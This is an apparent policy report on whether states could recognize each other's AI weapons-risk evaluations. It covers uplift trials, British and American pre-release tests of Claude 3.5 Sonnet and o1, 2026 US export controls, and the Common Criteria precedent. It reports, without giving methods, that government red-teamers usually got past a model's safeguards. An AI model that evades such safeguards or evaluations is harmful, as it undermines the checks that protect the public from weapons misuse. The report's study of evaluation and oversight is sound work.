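# Recognizing model findings, developer processes or whole national oversight systems for AI weapons risk

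## What states could recognize, and how an AI model is tested for weapons risk

Under a recognition agreement, one state accepts another state's assessment in place of its own. Governments use such agreements widely in trade and safety regulation, where they spare manufacturers from repeating the same test or inspection in every country where they sell. Some governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. This testing requires scarce specialists and, before a model's release, the developer's cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the United Kingdom that have set up an institute for this work. Most other states would have to rely on somebody else's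 result or do without one. If they want a recognition agreement, they first have to decide whether to accept a conclusion about one model, a developer's certified way of testing, or a partner's whole system of oversight.

Under a recognition agreement, one state (the recognizing state) gives up some of its own testing of AI models and relies on tests by another (the certifying state). Harmonization, by contrast, means that states adopt the same rules. Two countries could set the same limit on weapons uplift (how much a model improves a person's ability to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, compared with other available tools) and still each test every model themselves. Recognition and harmonization often go together, because a government is unlikely to accept a foreign test without knowing how the foreign laboratory ran it.

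### Test data, findings and decisions

An assessment of an AI model has three steps. First, testers test the model and collect data, such as scores, success rates and records of what the model did. Second, they or somebody else interpret the data and reach a finding, for instance that one version of a model gives a beginner little help beyond what a search engine offers. Reaching a finding requires someone to choose how much added help counts as serious. Third, someone with authority over the product decides whether the developer may release it as it stands, must first strengthen its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and access limits that restrict what users can obtain), or must hold it back. That decision depends on both the finding and how much risk a government will tolerate for the sake of a model's benefits.

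A state can accept foreign test data and still draw its own conclusions and make its own decisions. Chemical regulators have done this for decades through the Mutual Acceptance of Data system of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states. The laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, a national monitoring program must have inspected the laboratory, and that program must have passed an OECD evaluation. If a study meets all three conditions, every participating state has to accept the data, though only "for assessment purposes", in the words of the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. A regulator therefore cannot make a manufacturer repeat a foreign toxicity study that meets the conditions, but it still draws its own conclusion about the chemical and decides whether to allow it.

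Seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, also take part. In *Mutual Acceptance of Data system*, the OECD estimates that the system saves governments and producers more than €309 million a year. One advantage of the system is that a compound is still the same ten years after a laboratory tests it, whereas a developer can change an AI model, or the filters around it, overnight.

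### How testers assess weapons risk

The cheapest test is a fixed list of questions, on virology for example, that the model answers and software grades. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing institutes, describes several problems with such tests. A model that saw the questions during training will score too high, so it is better to keep the questions or answers private. If leading models all score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A model that refuses or misreads a question will score below its real ability. Testers counter this with capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading encourages testers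 to measure what software can score easily, which may be only a proxy for the ability they care about.

Question sets measure what a model knows, so to learn what it can do, testers give tasks to AI agents, which are models with added software (the "scaffolding") that lets them use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. In a typical hacking task, the tester builds an isolated computer network with security weaknesses, tells the agent to reach a protected file, and records how far it gets. The result depends on the model, the scaffolding, the set-up of the network, and how consistently the agent performs from one run to the next. Testers also use agent tasks in biology. In October 2026 AISI, the British testing institute, published an experiment on whether coding agents could rebuild specialized biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer gains less by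 restricting access to the original tool.

Experts also test models by hand. Red-teamers try to get past the safeguards and extract answers that the developer meant to block. Specialists in a field such as virology judge whether a model's work reaches a professional standard. The results of the two tests can differ, because a model may have extensive knowledge of dangerous science but also strong safeguards, at least until someone finds a way around them.

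A controlled trial comes closest to measuring weapons uplift itself. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

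From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The three middle tasks together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The organizers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and left them to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

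Before the trial, the researchers registered one main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through a task's steps, even when they did not finish it.

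It is debatable how much this should reassure a government. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing success or more than doubling it. Two governments could accept these numbers and still disagree, because one might conclude that AI gave novices no proven help while the other planned for the upper end of the range. An agreement to recognize only test data would leave that disagreement in place, whereas an agreement to recognize findings would require the recognizing state to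 accept the certifying state's interpretation.

The trial also suggests that a high benchmark score can overstate the danger from novices. Models of that period already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they did little for beginners in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may lack the knowledge to notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, a trial with inexperienced users can understate the danger from people who know how to work with AI. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, so more practiced users might have got more out of the same models.

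Most importantly, the result is about models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and the researchers added both to the models participants could use. The paper appeared six months after the last session. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic launched another model, Fable 5, in June 2026. Hong and colleagues advise against using their figures to estimate the worst case at the frontier. The trial provides a baseline and a method for testing the models on sale at the end of 2026, but a government that wanted a finding about one of them would need new data.

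### The institutions that test

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI is a research organization inside government, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it has to persuade developers to give it access to each new one. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had already declined twice within a month. On October 12, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

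In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in British arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They included the lack of statutory powers for model access and, separately, the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI can currently give a partner state data and findings, but it makes no release decisions that the partner could accept.

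In the United States, testing is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can also test a foreign model without an agreement if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run. CAISSI did this with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST also instructs CAISSI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A recognition agreement might serve that aim if other states accepted American tests in place of their own, but might conflict with it if American companies had to meet foreign conditions first.

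A June 2026 executive order adds a preview that gives the US government access to certain new models before anyone else. RUSI describes the preview as voluntary, with a classified threshold determining which models it covers. A foreign government therefore could not tell from the public rules which models American officials should have seen.

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. The Commission describes them in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has allowed the office to request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. These powers concern the European market,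 and the office intends to start with technical talks and use its legal powers only where talks are not enough. Much of what it examines will come from the developers, who must assess the risks of their most advanced models themselves.

NAAIMES connects these bodies. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network develops shared testing methods and does not license or ban models. Its first guidance, completed in July 2026, covers automated question-based tests. It does not cover red-teaming, hacking tasks for agents, trials with people or the interpretation of results. Members have therefore agreed on good practice for running one kind of test, but not yet on how to use test results to reach a finding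 about weapons risk.

Secrecy limits what states can exchange. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from the Canadian institute that testers should explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons and cyberattacks. This is sensible because publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers and spoil the test. But it means a recognizing state may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

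### Three things an agreement could cover

A model finding is a conclusion about the weapons risk of one specific version of an AI model. It is the narrowest thing states could recognize and the easiest to check, because another institute with access to the same version can repeat the tests. The parties also have to identify the tools and access the model had during testing, because a model with internet access and hacking tools can do things that the model alone cannot. AISI reports that testers agree they need to evaluate whole systems but have no settled practice for doing so.

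A process certificate is an official statement that a developer's way of testing and releasing models meets a standard. The recognizing state then relies on the developer's procedures for every model that passes through them. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related case, urging the US government to select developers for review instead of individual models. A frontier system's abilities depend on its model, scaffolding and computing power together, so a review of the model alone can miss abilities that users will have. However, a developer with good procedures can still misjudge one model, and a foreign government learns nothing about that model from the certificate.

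System recognition is a judgment that another state's laws, regulator and enforcement together give equivalent protection. The recognizing state could then avoid examining models or developers itself, and accept the other state's release decisions as well as its findings. This form of recognition also requires the most trust. The United Kingdom and the United States would be hard to recognize this way at present, because their testing institutes depend on voluntary access and a partner would have little enforcement to judge.

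How far a state can rely on any of the three depends on how the parties handle updates. A material update is a change to a model, its tools or its safeguards large enough to make an earlier finding unreliable. Somebody has to decide when a change is material, and the developer usually learns of the change first. The recognizing state saves no work if every small revision cancels a finding, but if none does, it ends up relying on a finding about a model that nobody uses any more.

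In self-assessment, a developer judges whether its own model or process meets a requirement. Developers know their models best and already test them under their own safety frameworks, but they also profit from release. If a developer's report carries an official seal, a recognizing state needs to know whether government testers repeated the experiments or an official only read the report.

It also needs a way to check the certifying state. In peer assessment, one state examines another's testers or inspectors. The OECD's chemicals system relies on something similar, since states don't have to accept foreign data until the OECD has evaluated the inspection program behind them. Governments have had to settle the same questions about updates, self-assessment and mutual scrutiny in software security, medicine, aviation and arms exports.

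### Where diplomacy stands

On September 21, 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. The version that the Dutch government released on September 22 listed 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with sufficient access. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

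The passage on trusted evaluation comes close to recognition, since a country without its own testers must get evaluations from someone else. But the signatories did not commit to accepting one another's results. The United States and the United Kingdom, which run CAISI and AISI respectively, had not signed by September 22, nor had China, France, Japan or India.

The United Kingdom, France, Japan, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on November 9. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor the European Commission did. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and particular attention to cyberattacks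 and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. That would make results easier to compare, but the exception for sensitive material is likely to remove much of what a foreign government would most want to see about weapons.

Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration gives legal effect to another state's finding about an AI model. The closest wording is the declaration's promise to ensure compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". An authority could use that wording to recognize a foreign standard for developers, but it could still judge for itself whether a given model meets the standard. The NAAIMES guidance does not require states to accept each other's findings either, and the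 European Commission's account of its new powers includes no obligation to follow a British or American result. Under these texts, governments can test a model jointly, as British and American institutes have done, or act on a foreign finding because they trust the people who made it, but neither choice obliges them to accept later findings.

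## Findings on single models: British and American testing, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding under which their countries would develop tests for advanced AI models together. It covered two new bodies, the UK AI Safety Institute (today's AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (the forerunner of NIST's present testing center). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists their plans: a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, possible staff exchanges, and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks. The British announcement, UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, adds that the institutes would share access to models. Neither announcement contains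 a promise to accept the other side's results.

The memorandum could not give the institutes access to unreleased models, which belong to the developers, so the institutes also needed agreements with the companies. The US government made its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. By May 2026 it had also reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

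### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Both institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. They had "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but their technical report does not give the number of days. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, looked for technical faults that might limit the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full tests and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The institutes published their report on November 19, four weeks after the release.

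The exercise covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. In biology, the American institute used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did significantly worse than human experts on molecular cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, where it could use analysis software. These questions concern ordinary research, and the American institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons. It noted that trials with people in a laboratory, of the kind Hong and colleagues later ran, could better indicate real-world effects. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

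For the hacking tests, the institutes hid a string of text, the "flag", in a computer system and gave the model ten attempts to find it. Their main score was the share of tasks the model solved at least once. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public tasks from hacking competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and had experts grade each one by the skill it demands. Sonnet solved 90% of the tasks at the level of a technically trained non-expert, against 82% for the best comparison model. At the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, it solved 36%, against 29%. Sonnet therefore scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American test and slightly above it in the British one, but the tasks differed, and gaps of this size may be within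 the margin of error.

Both institutes also tried to get past the safeguards, and both usually succeeded. US AISI and UK AISI's shorter account of the exercise, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that a developer may have other defenses besides the built-in ones they tested, and that the United States and the United Kingdom differ on which requests count as harmful. This difference complicates recognition, because two states could agree on how often a model answered a list of requests and still disagree about which ones it should have refused.

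### OpenAI's o1

In their second joint test, the institutes tested o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. They published their results on December 18. This time they tested three domains and left out safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

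OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of the model. It lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their software to help the model recover from errors, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the tasks, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It solved every task that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks. On the British tasks, it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. The British institute wrote that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Most of the institute's tasks required the skills of a non-expert or an apprentice, only two required an expert's skills, and none required the skills of a government's hackers. The institute ran no automated test of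 social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A foreign government could therefore learn something from these results about how much o1 helped amateurs, but very little about how useful it would be to a hostile state.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release by the developer | October 22, 2024 | December 5, 2024 |
| Publication of results | November 19, 2024 | December 18, 2024 |
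| American hacking test, 40 public tasks | 32.5% (best comparison model 35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British hacking test, non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British hacking test, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| American test of improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British software engineering test | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Published biology results | American only | American only |
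| Safeguards | Both institutes usually got past them | Not tested |

### What the two states accepted, and what an outsider can check

The British and American institutes ran independent tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. Neither government relied on the other's result in place of its own. The institutes printed their results side by side in the joint reports, each under the name of the institute that produced it. They did not produce a decision that a third country could adopt, and both reports carry a warning not to read the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

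Another government could still check much of this testing. The report on Sonnet identifies the released version by the dated name that software developers use to call it. LAB-Bench and Cybench are public. The institutes also described the agent software, the tools they gave it and the number of attempts. In the o1 test, for example, the American institute stopped each attempt at a Cybench task after 100 messages. A competent laboratory could run nearly the same tests, as long as Anthropic or OpenAI kept the version available. For Cybench, it would also need the American institute's corrections to some faulty tasks.

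It could not repeat the 32 private British hacking tasks, the private attacks on Sonnet's safeguards, or the unpublished biology tests. The British institute had good reasons to keep its tasks private, because a model is less likely to have seen them in training and the institute's staff could design them around specific kinds of misuse. But this means outsiders can most easily check the tests that a model may already have seen.

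Even the institutes' own numbers shifted within a month. In November the British institute reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. In December, when it used Sonnet as a comparison for o1, it reported 46%. The American institute's figure for Sonnet on Cybench rose from 32.5% to 35%. The November exercise used a pre-release version, which may explain part of the change. The British institute also had only 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 13 in December, so one more success raises the score by seven or eight points.

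The o1 report also gives two figures for o1's apprentice-level score, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. US AISI and UK AISI's shorter account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses 36%. A foreign government could not determine which figure is correct by repeating the test, because most of the tasks are private. It would have to ask the British institute for its records, and a recognition agreement would need to give it the right to do so.

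According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes also ran the same three public benchmarks on one model in October and November 2024. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. Their experts met weekly to coordinate. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but they wanted to learn how to test jointly and did not expect new results. Such an exercise can show whether laboratories get the same results from the same model, which a recognizing state would want to know before it gave up its own testing. The benchmarks covered harmless subjects, however, and weapons tests are harder to share.

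### Comparable methods and secret questions

The guidance that NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, completed in July 2026 addresses some of these difficulties. According to AISI, the guidance divides comparability into two parts: how testers generate a model's outputs, including the settings they use, and how they analyze those outputs, including the scoring rules. Scoring rules matter because two governments could publish different figures from identical data and appear to disagree. On Cybench, for example, o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but its average success rate per attempt was 34.5%. The guidance also covers the logs that testers should keep, which would help with a discrepancy like the one in the o1 report.

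Even when scores are comparable, governments must still decide what to do about them. In advice on using limited resources, which AISI also summarizes, the French testing institute INESIA says testers should first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find a signal. In 2024, the British and American institutes did not link their tests to release decisions in this way, and they expressly warned against using their results to make such decisions. Parties to a recognition agreement would have to go further and decide in advance, for instance, what score on a hacking test obliges a developer to strengthen its safeguards.

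The Canadian institute advises withholding weapons and cyber datasets, as well as details of successful attacks on safeguards. In 2024 the British institute was more cautious and published no biology findings. A government can withhold information from the public and still share it with an ally, so the Canadian position is compatible with recognition if the parties have a confidential channel. An ally could probably do little with a finding if the threshold, the test and the result were all secret.

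### A classified American benchmark

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the American preview of new models, creates a test of roughly this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* instead places the 30 days before the broader release. An allied testing institute could get a model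 several weeks earlier if it counts as a trusted partner than if it has to wait for the broader release.

The order rules out turning the process into a licensing regime. In late June, OpenAI executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet. Officials met technology companies on August 4 to finalize the review. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review would apply only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

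The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that adding an assessor would take time and money, but says these centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would give Americans a second opinion and might reassure allies a little, though every assessor would still answer to the US government.

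An ally that learned only of the label could treat it as a warning that American officials consider the model good at hacking, and could tighten its own precautions. The absence of a label would be much less useful, because the model might have scored below the threshold, it might be an open model outside the review, or its developer might not have taken part. The label also would not indicate anything about the strength of the safeguards or about biological or chemical weapons, which the benchmark does not cover.

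To recognize a finding, the ally would need more. The United States could give cleared foreign officials the threshold, the tasks and the results, and let them observe a test or run it themselves. It could also keep the tasks secret but let foreign experts examine the testers, for example by having them assess a model whose abilities both sides already know. This would protect the tasks better, but the ally would have to trust that the NSA tests an important new model as carefully as it tested the known one. If the United States did neither, an ally that accepted its result would be trusting the United States in general, which is closer to system recognition than to recognition of a model finding.

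### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Around the middle of June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive about Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic revoked access to both models.

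Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the administration wanted OpenAI to restrict its next model as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns. Access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The episode lasted less than three weeks.

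A recognition agreement for model findings would not have kept Fable 5 available to foreign users. Even if Canada, for example, had accepted an American finding that the model was safe enough to use, Canadians would have lost it in June, because an export control takes effect regardless of what another state has concluded about the risk. When the restrictions ended, Canada would have learned that the Commerce Department no longer objected, but it would have needed the department's evidence to know whether the model had changed, the safeguards had improved, or officials had simply revised their opinion.

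It can also be unclear what a finding about either of the two models covers. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected each to return to its "respective users", so Anthropic was offering them to different groups. Suppose two such products run on the same base model and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. A test of the base model's ability to plan a cyberattack would apply to both, while a test of the safeguards would apply only to the product that has them. If users found a way around those safeguards, the finding about the base model would still hold, but the one about the product would not.

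The 2024 tests differed in whether they covered a model's full safeguards. In the Sonnet exercise, the institutes measured both abilities and built-in safeguards. They tested o1 without its full safeguards, so the results could help in judging what o1 was able to do, but not what the public could get out of it. An agreement could therefore split each finding in two. One part would describe the base model's abilities with its safeguards off, and states could reuse it for every product built on that model. The other would cover a single product, including its filters, tools and user checks, and would lapse when any of these changed substantially.

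A drawback of the split is that the second part would expire often, because many of the changes that matter to the public are changes to safeguards. A government needs that part when it decides whether people may use a product. A state could rely on the first part alone and assume that any safeguard will eventually fail. That would be simpler, but it would treat a model open to everyone and one restricted to vetted defenders of computer networks as equally dangerous.

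### Britain's access in September and October 2026

The June order applied to users, but a later White House request concerned testers. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to certain US organizations.

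The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, a government has reason to look for them in its own networks before more people can use the model. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. By delaying those tests, the United States also delayed a second check on models that its own agencies and companies would use.

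The request lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, and American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reports that the decision covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI again depends on the companies' goodwill, as it did before September.

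A good recognition agreement could have made the dispute less serious. The White House wanted American agencies to go first. If the United States had been obliged to share its results with Britain, AISI could have studied them while it waited for the models, then focused on what the Americans had not tested. The 2024 partnership included plans to share information about models' capabilities and risks, but it was between institutes, and the request came from the White House. A recognizing state would therefore want the promise to share results to bind the whole government and to set a deadline.

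Two days after the reversal, on October 13, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". They plan to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. That could solve the problem raised by the Canadian institute's advice, since British testers could give Canadian officials results on weapons that neither side would publish.

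In their partnership, Britain and Canada also aim to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Such practices concern how organizations work, so recognizing them could lead to process certificates sooner than to the acceptance of findings about particular models. Coordinated evaluations could still be a step towards accepting such findings. If British testers examined a model's hacking ability while Canadian testers examined its knowledge of biology, each government would depend on the other for half of the result. The British and American governments did not depend on each other in this way in 2024. Britain and Canada would still need the developer's permission, and for American models they might also need the American government's.

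### Updates, self-assessment and scrutiny

A finding about one version of a model may not hold for an updated version, as the institutes warn in both 2024 reports. Anthropic sold both the June and the October 2024 versions of its model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On British tasks that involved exploiting a security weakness at the skill level of a technically trained non-expert, the June version succeeded in 59% of cases and the October version in 82%. An agreement that recognized a finding about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have covered both versions, so the parties would have to name the exact one.

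The institutes already rerun automated tests on older models for comparison, so they could also run them on each new version and reserve the slower work with experts for material updates. Publication delays are a bigger obstacle than the testing workload. In 2024 the public reports appeared 28 and 13 days after the models went on sale. A state that wanted to act before release would have to receive the findings when the developer does.

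A finding can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, because users discover new ways to use the model. In 2024, the institutes noted that people with more time would probably get better performance from the models and bypass Sonnet's safeguards more thoroughly. Reports of real incidents would help a recognizing state decide when to reopen a finding. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said on October 9, 2026, that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but an ally would benefit only if the United States shared those reports.

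Testing by government institutes relies less on a developer's self-assessment than a review of the developer's own report would, because institute staff choose the tasks, run them and grade the results. But the developer decides which version they receive and for how long, and it knows best how that version differs from the one it will sell. In the o1 exercise, the testers had an early version with known faults and incomplete safeguards. A recognition agreement could require the developer to declare every relevant difference before release and let the certifying state repeat some of the tests on the final product, whereas AISI can only request these measures.

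Britain and the United States are well placed to check each other's findings by testing the same version of a model, but they also have the least need for another country's findings. A country without a testing institute has to judge from the outside, and the best evidence it can hope for is that two independent teams reached similar conclusions. In 2024 such a country could compare two sets of published results on hacking, but on biology it had only the American results, which came from multiple-choice questions about ordinary laboratory research.

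## Certificates for single software products: the Common Criteria arrangement

Governments have accepted each other's findings about the security of individual IT products since 2000. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a Japanese ministry can buy a firewall that passed its evaluation in Sweden without evaluating it again. The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for stating what security a product offers and checking whether it does. According to Common Criteria, the members' joint website, the arrangement is meant to ensure that certified products "can be procured or used without the need for further evaluation". Each certificate covers one version of one product, so the arrangement is the closest existing precedent for an agreement to recognize findings about AI models.

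### From the security target to acceptance abroad

A developer that wants a certificate first writes a security target. This document identifies the product and its version, specifies which parts the evaluation will cover, lists the threats those parts should withstand, and describes their security functions. The developer can write these claims from scratch or take them from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

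The developer then hires a laboratory licensed by the national certification body. The laboratory compares the product and its documentation with the security target, runs tests, searches for weaknesses and writes a technical report. The certification body supervises this work, reviews the report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate and publishes a shorter report. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* shows that national certification bodies differ a good deal. The American one belongs to the Department of Defense and the Spanish one to the national intelligence service, while a private company, TrustCB, runs the Dutch scheme.

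Other members then recognize the certificate, which means they accept the finding that the product meets its security target but still decide whether to buy it. A careful buyer will also read the security target, because the developer chooses what goes into it. The laboratory may, for example, have examined a database's password checks but not its remote access.

### Assurance levels and the 2014 reform

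The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, which Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* describes as sets of requirements that mark points on a predefined scale. At level 1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions against its documentation. Level 2 adds basic design information and evidence of the developer's own tests. Level 3 adds checks on how the developer protects its development site, and level 4 requires a more detailed design and some of the source code. From level 5, the developer must describe the design in increasingly formal terms, which become mathematical at level 7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence, not that the product has more protections.

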